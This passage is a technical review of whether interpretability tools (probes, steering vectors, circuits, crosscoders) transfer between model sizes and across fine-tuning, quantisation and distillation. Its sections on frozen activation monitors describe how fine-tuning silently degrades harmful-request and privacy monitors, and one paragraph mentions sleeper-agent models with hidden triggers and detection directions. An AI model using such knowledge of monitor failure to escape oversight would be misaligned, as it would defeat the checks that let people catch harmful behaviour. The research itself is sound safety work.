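$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx R\,h_B + c$$

The texts don't have to be labelled or involve the concept. The researcher has to fit both $M$ and $R$, because $M$ maps between spaces of different widths and so has no inverse to use as $R$.

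Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive a separate rule for each use of a direction. Steering means adding a vector $d$ to the model's activations to change its behaviour. If the activation in $A$ moves from $h_A$ to $h_A + d$, the corresponding activation in $B$ moves by

$$\big(M(h_A+d)+b\big)-\big(M h_A+b\big)=Md$$

A probe $w$ doesn't move anything. It turns an activation into a score, $w^\top h_A$. To get the same score from an activation in $B$, we first have to express that activation in $A$'s terms:

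$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top(R\,h_B+c)=(R^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The converted probe is therefore $R^\top w$, using the transpose of the reverse map. The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

A two-dimensional example shows why the difference matters. Leave out the offsets and suppose that

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

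The vector $(1,1)$ in $A$ becomes $Md=(2,2)$ in $B$ for steering, but $R^\top w=(0,1)$ for probing. Suppose two texts have activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,4)$ in $A$. The original probe scores them 4 and 5. Their activations in $B$ are $(6,4)$ and $(2,5)$, and the converted probe $(0,1)$ again gives 4 and 5. If we used $(2,2)$ as the probe, the scores would be 20 and 14, which reverses the order of the texts.

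The two rules agree if the map only rotates the space, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. But maps between real models also stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two rules can disagree.

### Model stitching

Sadeghi and Becker credit both rules to Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Stitching means running a text through the early layers of one model, mapping the activations into another model, and running the second model's later layers on the result. If the combination predicts text well, the map has preserved much of the information the later layers use. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi used stitching to compare image representations in 2015.

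Chen and colleagues stitched three pairs of models, each pair from a single family: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained the two maps for each pair together, penalizing differences between an original activation and the result of converting it to the other model and back.

| Smaller and larger model | Loss, smaller alone | Loss, larger alone | Loss, smaller into larger | Loss, larger into smaller |
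|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predict text, but none has a lower loss than the smaller model alone. Converting activations from the smaller model to the larger and back raised the loss by less than 1%, while converting from the larger to the smaller and back raised it by 1.4% to 13%. This difference makes sense because the smaller model has fewer dimensions. For the same reason, directions converted from the smaller model can cover only part of the larger model's space. If the larger model represents a concept outside that part, no converted direction can match it exactly.

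Probes transferred well from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, they were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself. The steering experiments used the Gemma pair. Converted directions for making a model reply in another language worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

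Chen and colleagues also converted whole sparse autoencoders. The converted autoencoders were too poor to use directly, but they were a good starting point for training. In Pythia, the larger model's autoencoder reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation when training started from a converted one.

In the GPT-2 pair, individual features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for particular topics tended to transfer either very well or badly. An average over many features can therefore hide poor transfer of the one a researcher cares about.

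### The best probe may be a poor steering direction

Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering on different pairs of models, so their results don't show which transfers better. Sadeghi and Becker tested both on the same three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. These models come from different families, so the results are only indirect evidence about different sizes within one family.

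Even within one model, the direction that best detects a concept usually isn't the best one for steering. Suppose true and false statements differ by one unit along each of two coordinates, but the first coordinate also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. A good probe relies mostly on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. But we have to change both coordinates to turn the typical activation for a false statement into the typical one for a true statement.

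Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two classes' average activations, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for noisy coordinates, and a very large one gives nearly the same direction as $\Delta\mu$. In the example, $\Delta\mu$ is $(1,1)$. If the variances are 9 and 1, the fully corrected direction is proportional to $(1/9,1)$.

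Steering directions were compared at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness, the best probes had AUROCs of about 0.96 but steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as $\Delta\mu$. For sentiment, directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ also steered better. In Gemma, $\Delta\mu$ for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, yet adding it changed the model's answers in the expected direction.

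This weakens the negative results in the capitulation study, which used a difference of means both to predict flips and to ablate. Gemma's truthfulness direction would have fallen far below the 0.70 threshold, even though it can steer the model and a corrected version detects truthfulness almost perfectly. The smaller Qwen and Llama models might also contain a usable direction that a plain difference of means misses, but a correction would be hard to estimate from a few dozen questions.

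### Probes transfer more reliably

For the comparison across models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts and converted directions between every pair of models, in both directions. With two concepts, this gave 12 cases. They measured how much of the target's own above-chance performance a converted probe kept:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC of converted probe}-0.5}{\text{AUROC of target's own probe}-0.5}$$

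If the target model's own probe scores 0.96 and the converted probe scores 0.89, the converted probe keeps 0.39/0.46, or 85%, of the other's score above 0.5. Converted probes kept 81% to 91%. Converted mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean differences, and did worse than the converted probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and compresses differences near the top. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine cases. Sadeghi and Becker describe the result as a tendency. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the categories they had set in advance, and all 12 come from the same three models.

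The evidence that the conversion rule matters is clearer. Probes converted into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance performance, but with the steering rule they kept at most 17%. Gemma's mean differences steered the other two models at 62% to 81% of full strength when converted correctly, but had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, with the probe rule. The wrong rule did less damage between Llama and Qwen, so a researcher could use it there without noticing the mistake.

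### From 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) converted a steering direction across a much larger range of sizes within one family. Reasoning models write out their working before answering, and often stop to check it. To make Qwen3-1.7B check less, Vitenko built a direction using two auxiliary models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds an activation from a description.

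The source was a single solution to a competition problem. At 35 points where the model was about to doubt itself, Vitenko rewrote the end of the description to predict an ordinary next step. The difference between the activations rebuilt from the new and old descriptions, averaged over the 35 points, gave a direction $N$ of length 1. While the model solves other problems, a program changes its activation at paragraph breaks:

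$$h'=h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert N$$

At $\alpha=1$, the added vector is as long as the activation. Vitenko fitted affine maps from the 1.7B model to three larger Qwen3 models and chose a new $\alpha$ for each. In the table, the second number in a name like 30B-A3B is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | $\alpha$ | Tokens saved on 400 MATH questions | Change in accuracy on those questions | Change in accuracy on competition problems |
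|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

The savings are similar partly by design. For each larger model, Vitenko picked the strength that came closest to matching the 1.7B model's saving on a set of development questions, as long as accuracy didn't fall too far. So the similarity is not good evidence that the direction is equally important in all four models.

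The controls are better evidence that the direction has a specific effect. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers about 7% longer in the 8B and 30B models, and 3.5% longer in the 235B model. Vitenko also built difference-of-means directions from the 8B and 30B models' own activations and tuned them separately. These shortened answers by 26.7% and 25.9%, a little less than the converted direction did.

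Accuracy on competition problems also fell at every model size, perhaps because the models need more of their checks on hard problems. This harm was hard to detect on the 400 MATH questions in the larger models, which already got at least 97.8% of them right.

Vitenko separately tested whether the auxiliary models trained on Qwen3-1.7B could describe and rebuild the activations of larger models. For the 1.7B model, the rebuilt activations accounted for 0.632 of the variance. For the 8B and 30B models, after conversion into the 1.7B model's space and back, the figures were 0.334 and 0.386. These figures measure how much of a whole activation is preserved when it is put into words, and give little information about how well one steering direction transfers.

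The conversion alone, without the text step, preserved 0.584 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.686 in the 30B model. In the 8B model, the maps lost 0.416 of the variance and the text step lost a further 0.250. In the 30B model, the two losses were about equal. These figures don't support Vitenko's view that the text step caused most of the loss. A steering direction can evidently work in a larger model even when the maps lose a good deal of information about that model's activations.

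### What a successful conversion shows

If a converted direction works, the map has matched a direction in the source model with one that has a similar effect in the target, but the target may not normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. For example, Vitenko's direction shortens the 235B model's reasoning, but something else might normally determine when that model checks its work.

Directions converted between models can match only loosely. Sadeghi and Becker converted sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The converted directions were no closer to Gemma's own mean difference than directions made from shuffled labels were, but they still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Chen and colleagues took a feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small and converted it to GPT-2 medium. It still switched off a head there, but it also seemed to do the opposite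 elsewhere, which they couldn't explain.

A researcher should always convert random directions with the same map and apply them at a comparable strength, because any large enough push can change a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know". On questions where the models gave inconsistent wrong answers, the intended direction raised the rate of this response by 44 points in Llama and 30 in Qwen. A random direction with the same side effect on neutral text still raised it by 7 and 9 points.

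A failed conversion is also hard to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A converted direction may therefore fail because the map is poor for that kind of text, even if the target model has a working direction of its own.

Anyone with labelled examples should also fit a direction in the target model and compare it with the converted one. This could help with the capitulation study, which only fitted directions separately in each model. If the direction from Qwen2.5-7B, converted to the 3B model, predicted flips there much better than the 3B model's own direction, which scored 0.617, the smaller model would have a usable direction that the original search had missed.

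## Check explanations after fine-tuning and other updates

When a developer fine-tunes or compresses a model, the new version starts from the old one's weights, so its head numbers and the axes of its residual stream still correspond to the old ones. A researcher can therefore apply an old probe or list of heads to the new version without first matching components between the two, and the explanation has a better chance of holding than in a model of another size.

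Fine-tuning doesn't change a model's width, which makes failures easy to miss. Applying a probe to a model of another width causes an error, but a probe from Qwen2.5-7B runs normally on any fine-tuned version of that model. It returns a score for every prompt, even if the score no longer means anything. If the probe is there to raise an alarm, a lack of alarms doesn't show whether it still works.

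Updates differ in how much they change:

- Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory. The aim is to keep the outputs the same.
- Adapters add a small trained correction to frozen weights. In the common method LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model uses $W+BA$ in place of a weight matrix $W$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.
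- Instruction tuning continues training on example conversations, usually adjusting all the weights.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good outputs, such as correct answers to maths problems.
- A new release under the same name may come from a new pretraining run, in which case its heads and axes have no fixed relation to the old ones.

We would expect the disturbance to grow roughly in this order, though the little evidence there is on reinforcement learning doesn't fit.

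### Frozen monitors after quantisation and adapters

An activation monitor is a probe that runs alongside a deployed model and flags, for example, harmful requests. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models, and applied the unchanged probes to the updated models' activations. One monitor detected harmful prompts, another detected personal information, and a third detected high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar.

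The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, in layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each combination of model, monitor and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different 85% sample of the training data.

The twelve updates included five kinds of quantisation, three of which were available only for Qwen. Duan also trained LoRA adapters on three datasets (general instructions, safety and refusals, and rewriting text to remove personal information) and tested each adapter both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which combines an adapter with a 4-bit model, using the safety data. Duan made 2,520 comparisons, all with probes that had an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update.

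| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantisation (Qwen only) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 quantisation (Qwen only) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

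Fine-tuning often made the probes work less well, while quantisation hardly affected them. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the problem comes from the change in weights, not from how the adapter runs.

The 2,520 comparisons are not fully independent, because the five probes in each combination share most of their training data. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is far too large for this overlap to explain, and it appeared in both models. The evidence that QLoRA is the most damaging update is weaker. The LoRA figures average over three datasets, while the QLoRA figures cover only the safety data, which did the most harm to the harmfulness monitor.

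### Which monitors fail

| Monitor | Median original AUROC | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These percentages understate the problem for fine-tuned models, because a third of the comparisons involve quantisation. Duan's totals imply that fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for at least 82% of the privacy probes, but for at most 12% of the refusal-compliance probes.

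The monitors that started with the highest AUROC also lost the least, perhaps partly because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum of 1. If we convert the medians to a scale without this ceiling, the privacy monitor loses about a third of its separation and the other three lose roughly a tenth. The privacy monitor therefore seems more fragile, but the order of the other three is doubtful.

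Duan suggests that specific details such as personal data may lie along directions with little variation, which training can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also directly changed how the model handles personal information, but this explains at most part of the privacy probes' decline, because they declined by similar amounts under safety training. Safety training left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin the probe for it.

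A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger loss in practice, because a monitor is only useful if false alarms are rare. The high-stakes monitor's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but when the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary prompts raised an alarm, the share of high-stakes prompts it caught fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

### Predicting which probes to recheck

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUROC before testing the updated model. The predictors, which included random forests, used the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and features of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes' averages. Duan compared them with lookup tables that give the average change for similar cases.

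The measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes is exactly right and 0 if it is no better than random. Each row of the table shows how well the predictions worked for something absent from the training data.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |
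| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |

The learned predictors were clearly better for new kinds of update, but hardly better for a new model. There were only two models, so each predictor in the last row had learned from just one. Predictions like these can help someone with many probes decide which to recheck first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

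### Realigning activations without labels

A failed probe doesn't mean that the model has lost the information. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. But training a new probe requires labelled examples, so Duan also tested a repair that needs only unlabelled prompts:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and new versions, and record both sets of activations at the probe's layer.
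2. Fit a map $A$ that turns each new activation into the corresponding old one.
3. When the new version is in use, convert its activation $\phi'(x)$ with $A$ before giving it to the old probe $h$:

$$\text{score}=h\big(A\,\phi'(x)\big)$$

This is similar to fitting maps between models of different sizes, except that both versions have the same width and start from the same weights. The same map can be used for every probe at that layer, but the researcher has to fit a new one after each update.

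Duan tested the repair in 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. A case counted as repaired if the probe regained at least half of the lost AUROC or rose back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.85 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71. The actual recoveries were much better. The privacy probes had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching each activation with its counterpart.

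### Instruction tuning and distillation

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) found that probes trained on base models mostly still work on chat models. Duan's results might lead us to expect them to fail, because full instruction tuning changes more weights than an adapter does. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B). He applied them unchanged to each model's instruction-tuned version and to a reasoning version, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

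Tsatsos also measured the angle between the old and new versions' safety directions. A version's safety direction is the difference between its average activations for unsafe prompts and for safe prompts.

| | Instruction-tuned versions | Reasoning versions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 17° to 34° | 31° to 35° |
| Change in AUROC, held-out types of training prompt | −0.006 to +0.027 | −0.011 to +0.010 |
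| Change in AUROC, independent prompts | +0.011 to +0.053 | −0.015 to +0.042 |

The direction rotated considerably, but the probes worked about as well as before. A probe's score depends only on how far an activation extends along the probe's weights, so movement at right angles to those weights doesn't change the score. If the two classes formed round clouds and rotation were the only change, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them, or 87% for an angle of 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than $\cos\theta$ for their angles. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts. The angle between two versions' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

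These results conflict less with Duan's than they first seem to. Tsatsos's training prompts come from XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Duan used the same set for the refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable of the four. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan averaged over every layer tested.

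The position of the probe may matter too. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, without the chat format. Duan read the last token of the formatted prompt, which comes after the user's text and just before the model's answer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that post-training has much of its effect at such positions. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions by swapping activations between them at selected positions. From the middle layers onwards, the change in the model's answers came from the positions after the user's text, not from those in the text itself. A probe on the user's text may therefore still work after an update that spoils a probe at the answer position. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos tested this directly.

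Laubrock's results also show that a probe can keep working while the behaviour it is supposed to explain changes. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, even when the statements contained a negation. Several base models still answered poorly about negated statements, and post-training largely corrected this. When the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, probes also separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In both cases, post-training mainly changed how the model turned information into an answer, and someone who checked only the probe would have missed that change.

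Tsatsos's probes also needed new thresholds. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUROC barely reflected this increase, because the scores of safe and unsafe prompts can rise together without changing their order.

Some of the transfer may come from the wording of the prompts, which is the same for every version. On the independent prompts, a classifier given only the text had an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. A probe that mostly detects alarming words should transfer easily, but it doesn't explain much about how the model decides what is harmful.

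A transfer test also requires a probe that worked on the original model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept a probe only if it reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on its training data, and checked it on held-out data before freezing it and applying it to fine-tuned versions.

### Reusing steering vectors

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested whether vectors that improve one version of a model also improve another. They left the model's weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train one vector for each layer, which they added to the residual stream. They then moved the full set of vectors from one version (the donor) to another (the recipient) and measured

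$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{s_{\text{donor}}-s_0}{s_{\text{own}}-s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the recipient's maths score without vectors, $s_{\text{own}}$ is its score with vectors trained for it, and $s_{\text{donor}}$ is its score with the donor's vectors. If the recipient scores 40 without vectors, 50 with its own and 45 with the donor's, the gain is 0.5.

| Donor and recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
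|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math to Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math to Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Most borrowed vectors helped, but much less than the recipient's own. In all three groups, vectors from the base model helped the Instruct version more than the Instruct version's vectors helped the base model. The worst result came from Qwen2.5-7B, where vectors from the Math version made the Instruct version perform worse than it did without any vectors. The ratio of this effect to the gain from the Instruct version's own vectors was −0.34, which could be a small loss in points if that gain was small.

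Sinii and colleagues infer that fine-tuning largely preserves the directions that improve mathematical performance. This is too strong for some pairs, since gains were low between the Instruct and Math versions. A vector from another version can also help for a fairly superficial reason. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only for the last layer mainly made the model begin its answers with "To". Adding that word to the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's effect. The transfer experiment used vectors in every layer, which probably do more than this, but a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that two versions share a method of reasoning.

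### When fine-tuning changes a circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), an early study of circuits, suggested that fine-tuning leaves them mostly intact. The study looked at how models keep track of which thing in a text has which property. Fine-tuning on mathematics made models much better at this, but the original and fine-tuned versions used mostly the same circuit. When the researchers ran only the original model's circuit inside the fine-tuned versions, it outperformed the whole original model. The circuit tracked the position of the right item in every version, and the fine-tuned versions handled that information better.

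The original model could already do that task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead chose five kinds of maths problem that models did badly before fine-tuning, such as addition and finding the least common multiple. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA and used EAP-IG to extract circuits containing 5% of the model's edges at successive points during fine-tuning. The circuits' nodes (attention heads and MLP blocks) stayed largely the same. As a proportion of their number in the first circuit, the edges changed two to three times as much as the nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers.

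Edges would probably change more than nodes even if the differences were only noise, because a node can stay in the circuit as long as it has one selected edge. The circuits extracted before fine-tuning reproduced the original model's output fairly closely, but that output was usually wrong, so they weren't circuits for doing arithmetic correctly. The study therefore gives good reason to look for a new circuit after a model is trained on a new skill, but it is weaker evidence that training rewires a circuit that already works.

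Some evidence suggests that the edge changes reflect more than noise. When Wang, Hu and colleagues gave larger adapters to the layers whose edges changed most, accuracy was 2.46% higher on average than with a standard adapter of similar size.

The training method may also affect which circuit a model ends up with. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares how Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B refuse requests after different kinds of post-training. One method trains the model to imitate example answers, another adds written reasoning before the decision to refuse, and a third, ORPO, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Tsatsos's summary, the way a model computes refusal depends on the method, and some methods produce a distinct mechanism. The training data also differed somewhat, because ORPO needs paired answers and used 11,179 prompts instead of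 20,000. Still, an explanation of refusal in one chat version may not apply to another chat version of the same base model.

### Reinforcement learning and new releases

Tsatsos had planned to include models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations had hardly changed. For the same prompt, activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the reasoning models fine-tuned on R1's samples. A frozen probe would almost certainly still work on a model that had changed so little. However, he checked only a few open models, and longer or broader reinforcement learning could change activations much more.

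Small internal changes can also have large effects on behaviour. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, one trained vector per layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average maths score from 14.3% to 42.9%, almost as much as reinforcement learning on all its weights (43.8%). So if activations remain similar after an update, that is a reason to expect an old probe to work, but the model may still behave differently.

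Explanations may not transfer to a newly pretrained release. Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and found directions that could be used to detect when they were about to misbehave. Tsatsos reports that these directions worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if the agents shared a base model, but not across base models. Before reusing an explanation on a release with a familiar name, a researcher should find out whether the developer started from the old weights. If not, comparing the two releases is like comparing models with different seeds or sizes, even if their layer and head numbers match.

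### Crosscoders

Testing an old explanation on a new version won't reveal mechanisms that only the new version has. A crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary that Bayazit and colleagues fitted to checkpoints from pretraining, can help to find them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The method works as follows:

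1. Run the same text through both models and record their activations at the same layer.
2. Pass both activations to a single encoder, which gives each feature $j$ a strength $f_j(x)$. Most strengths are zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activation from the same strengths, but with a separate vector for each feature in each model:

$$h^{\text{base}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x)\approx\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

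4. Train the encoder and the vectors to rebuild both activations accurately from few active features.
5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

If the vectors are equally long, $\Delta_j$ is 0.5 and the feature appears to be shared. If the base vector has length zero, $\Delta_j$ is 1 and the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

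Earlier crosscoders had found many features of this second kind, which looked like concepts that chat training had added. Minder and colleagues showed that most of these features in their own crosscoder came from the way it kept the number of active features low. It used an L1 penalty, which for each feature is

$$f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big)$$

This can mislead in two ways. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, shrinking its base vector to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, making the feature look chat-only. The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder learns one shared feature or splits it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together, so training does not favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific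 features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To check a suspicious feature, they found the multiple $\beta$ of its chat vector that best accounts for the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. If the ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have the feature. They could also tell the two errors apart by where the missing feature appeared. A shrunken feature appears in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a split feature appears in the part that it reconstructed with other features.

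Training with BatchTopK corrected the problem. It has no penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. A split feature uses two of these places, so training favours a shared feature instead. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the check, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several reasons to refuse.

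Minder and colleagues confirmed the difference with an intervention. They added the chat vectors of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of the answer, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

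About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each conversation turn. This fits Laubrock's finding that post-training has much of its effect after the user's text.

Even with the corrected crosscoder, adding all its features closed only 59% of the gap over full answers. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. Tsatsos describes a study of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 in which features from the base models stayed relevant in the chat models but responded to different inputs. A feature with vectors of equal length in both models may therefore still need a new description for the chat model.

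### From shared features to shared circuits

A crosscoder of this kind compares a single layer, so it can show that two models share a feature but not that they compute it in the same way. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the idea to whole circuits in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* by learning features that span both layers and models. They tested the method on pairs of large vision models that recognise the same objects.

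For each pair of models, Thasarathan and colleagues extracted both models' circuits for a class such as "rabbit" and kept only the features that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit. So two models can represent the same concept even though only one relies on it for the task, and comparing features alone would miss this difference. Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to another without further training. They haven't shown that the method works for language models. If it does, it could help distinguish a chat version that kept its base model's circuit from one that kept only the features.

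## Decide whether to expect transfer to an untested model

Researchers sometimes have to decide how far to trust an explanation in a model nobody has examined, either before testing it or without any way to test it. Six things might help predict whether the explanation will transfer: shared ancestry, the same attention design, similar size, equal accuracy on the task, similar representations, and a function closely tied to the training objective.

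### Ancestry, design and size

Inherited weights are the best reason to expect transfer. Most probes and circuits from an original model still worked at least partly when researchers tried them on fine-tuned or quantised versions. Models that share only a training recipe inherit no weights from one another.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, which uses a smaller model's circuit to predict the circuit in a larger target model, lets us compare the two kinds of relationship. The paper gives each circuit a faithfulness score averaged over circuit sizes. An untrained mapping scores about 0.25. The last column below shows the predicted circuit's improvement over that baseline as a share of the improvement from a circuit found directly in the target. It is calculated from the paper's scores for multiple-choice questions.

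| Source and target | Predicted circuit | Circuit found directly | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

The 1B and 3B Llama models appear, from their numbers of heads and MLP blocks, to be the pruned Llama 3.2 versions, so common ancestry may explain why prediction worked better in Llama. But the 105% is high largely because the predicted circuit is compared with a weak one. The predicted circuits score about the same in all three Llama rows, while the circuit found directly in the 3B model is much worse than the one found in the 8B model.

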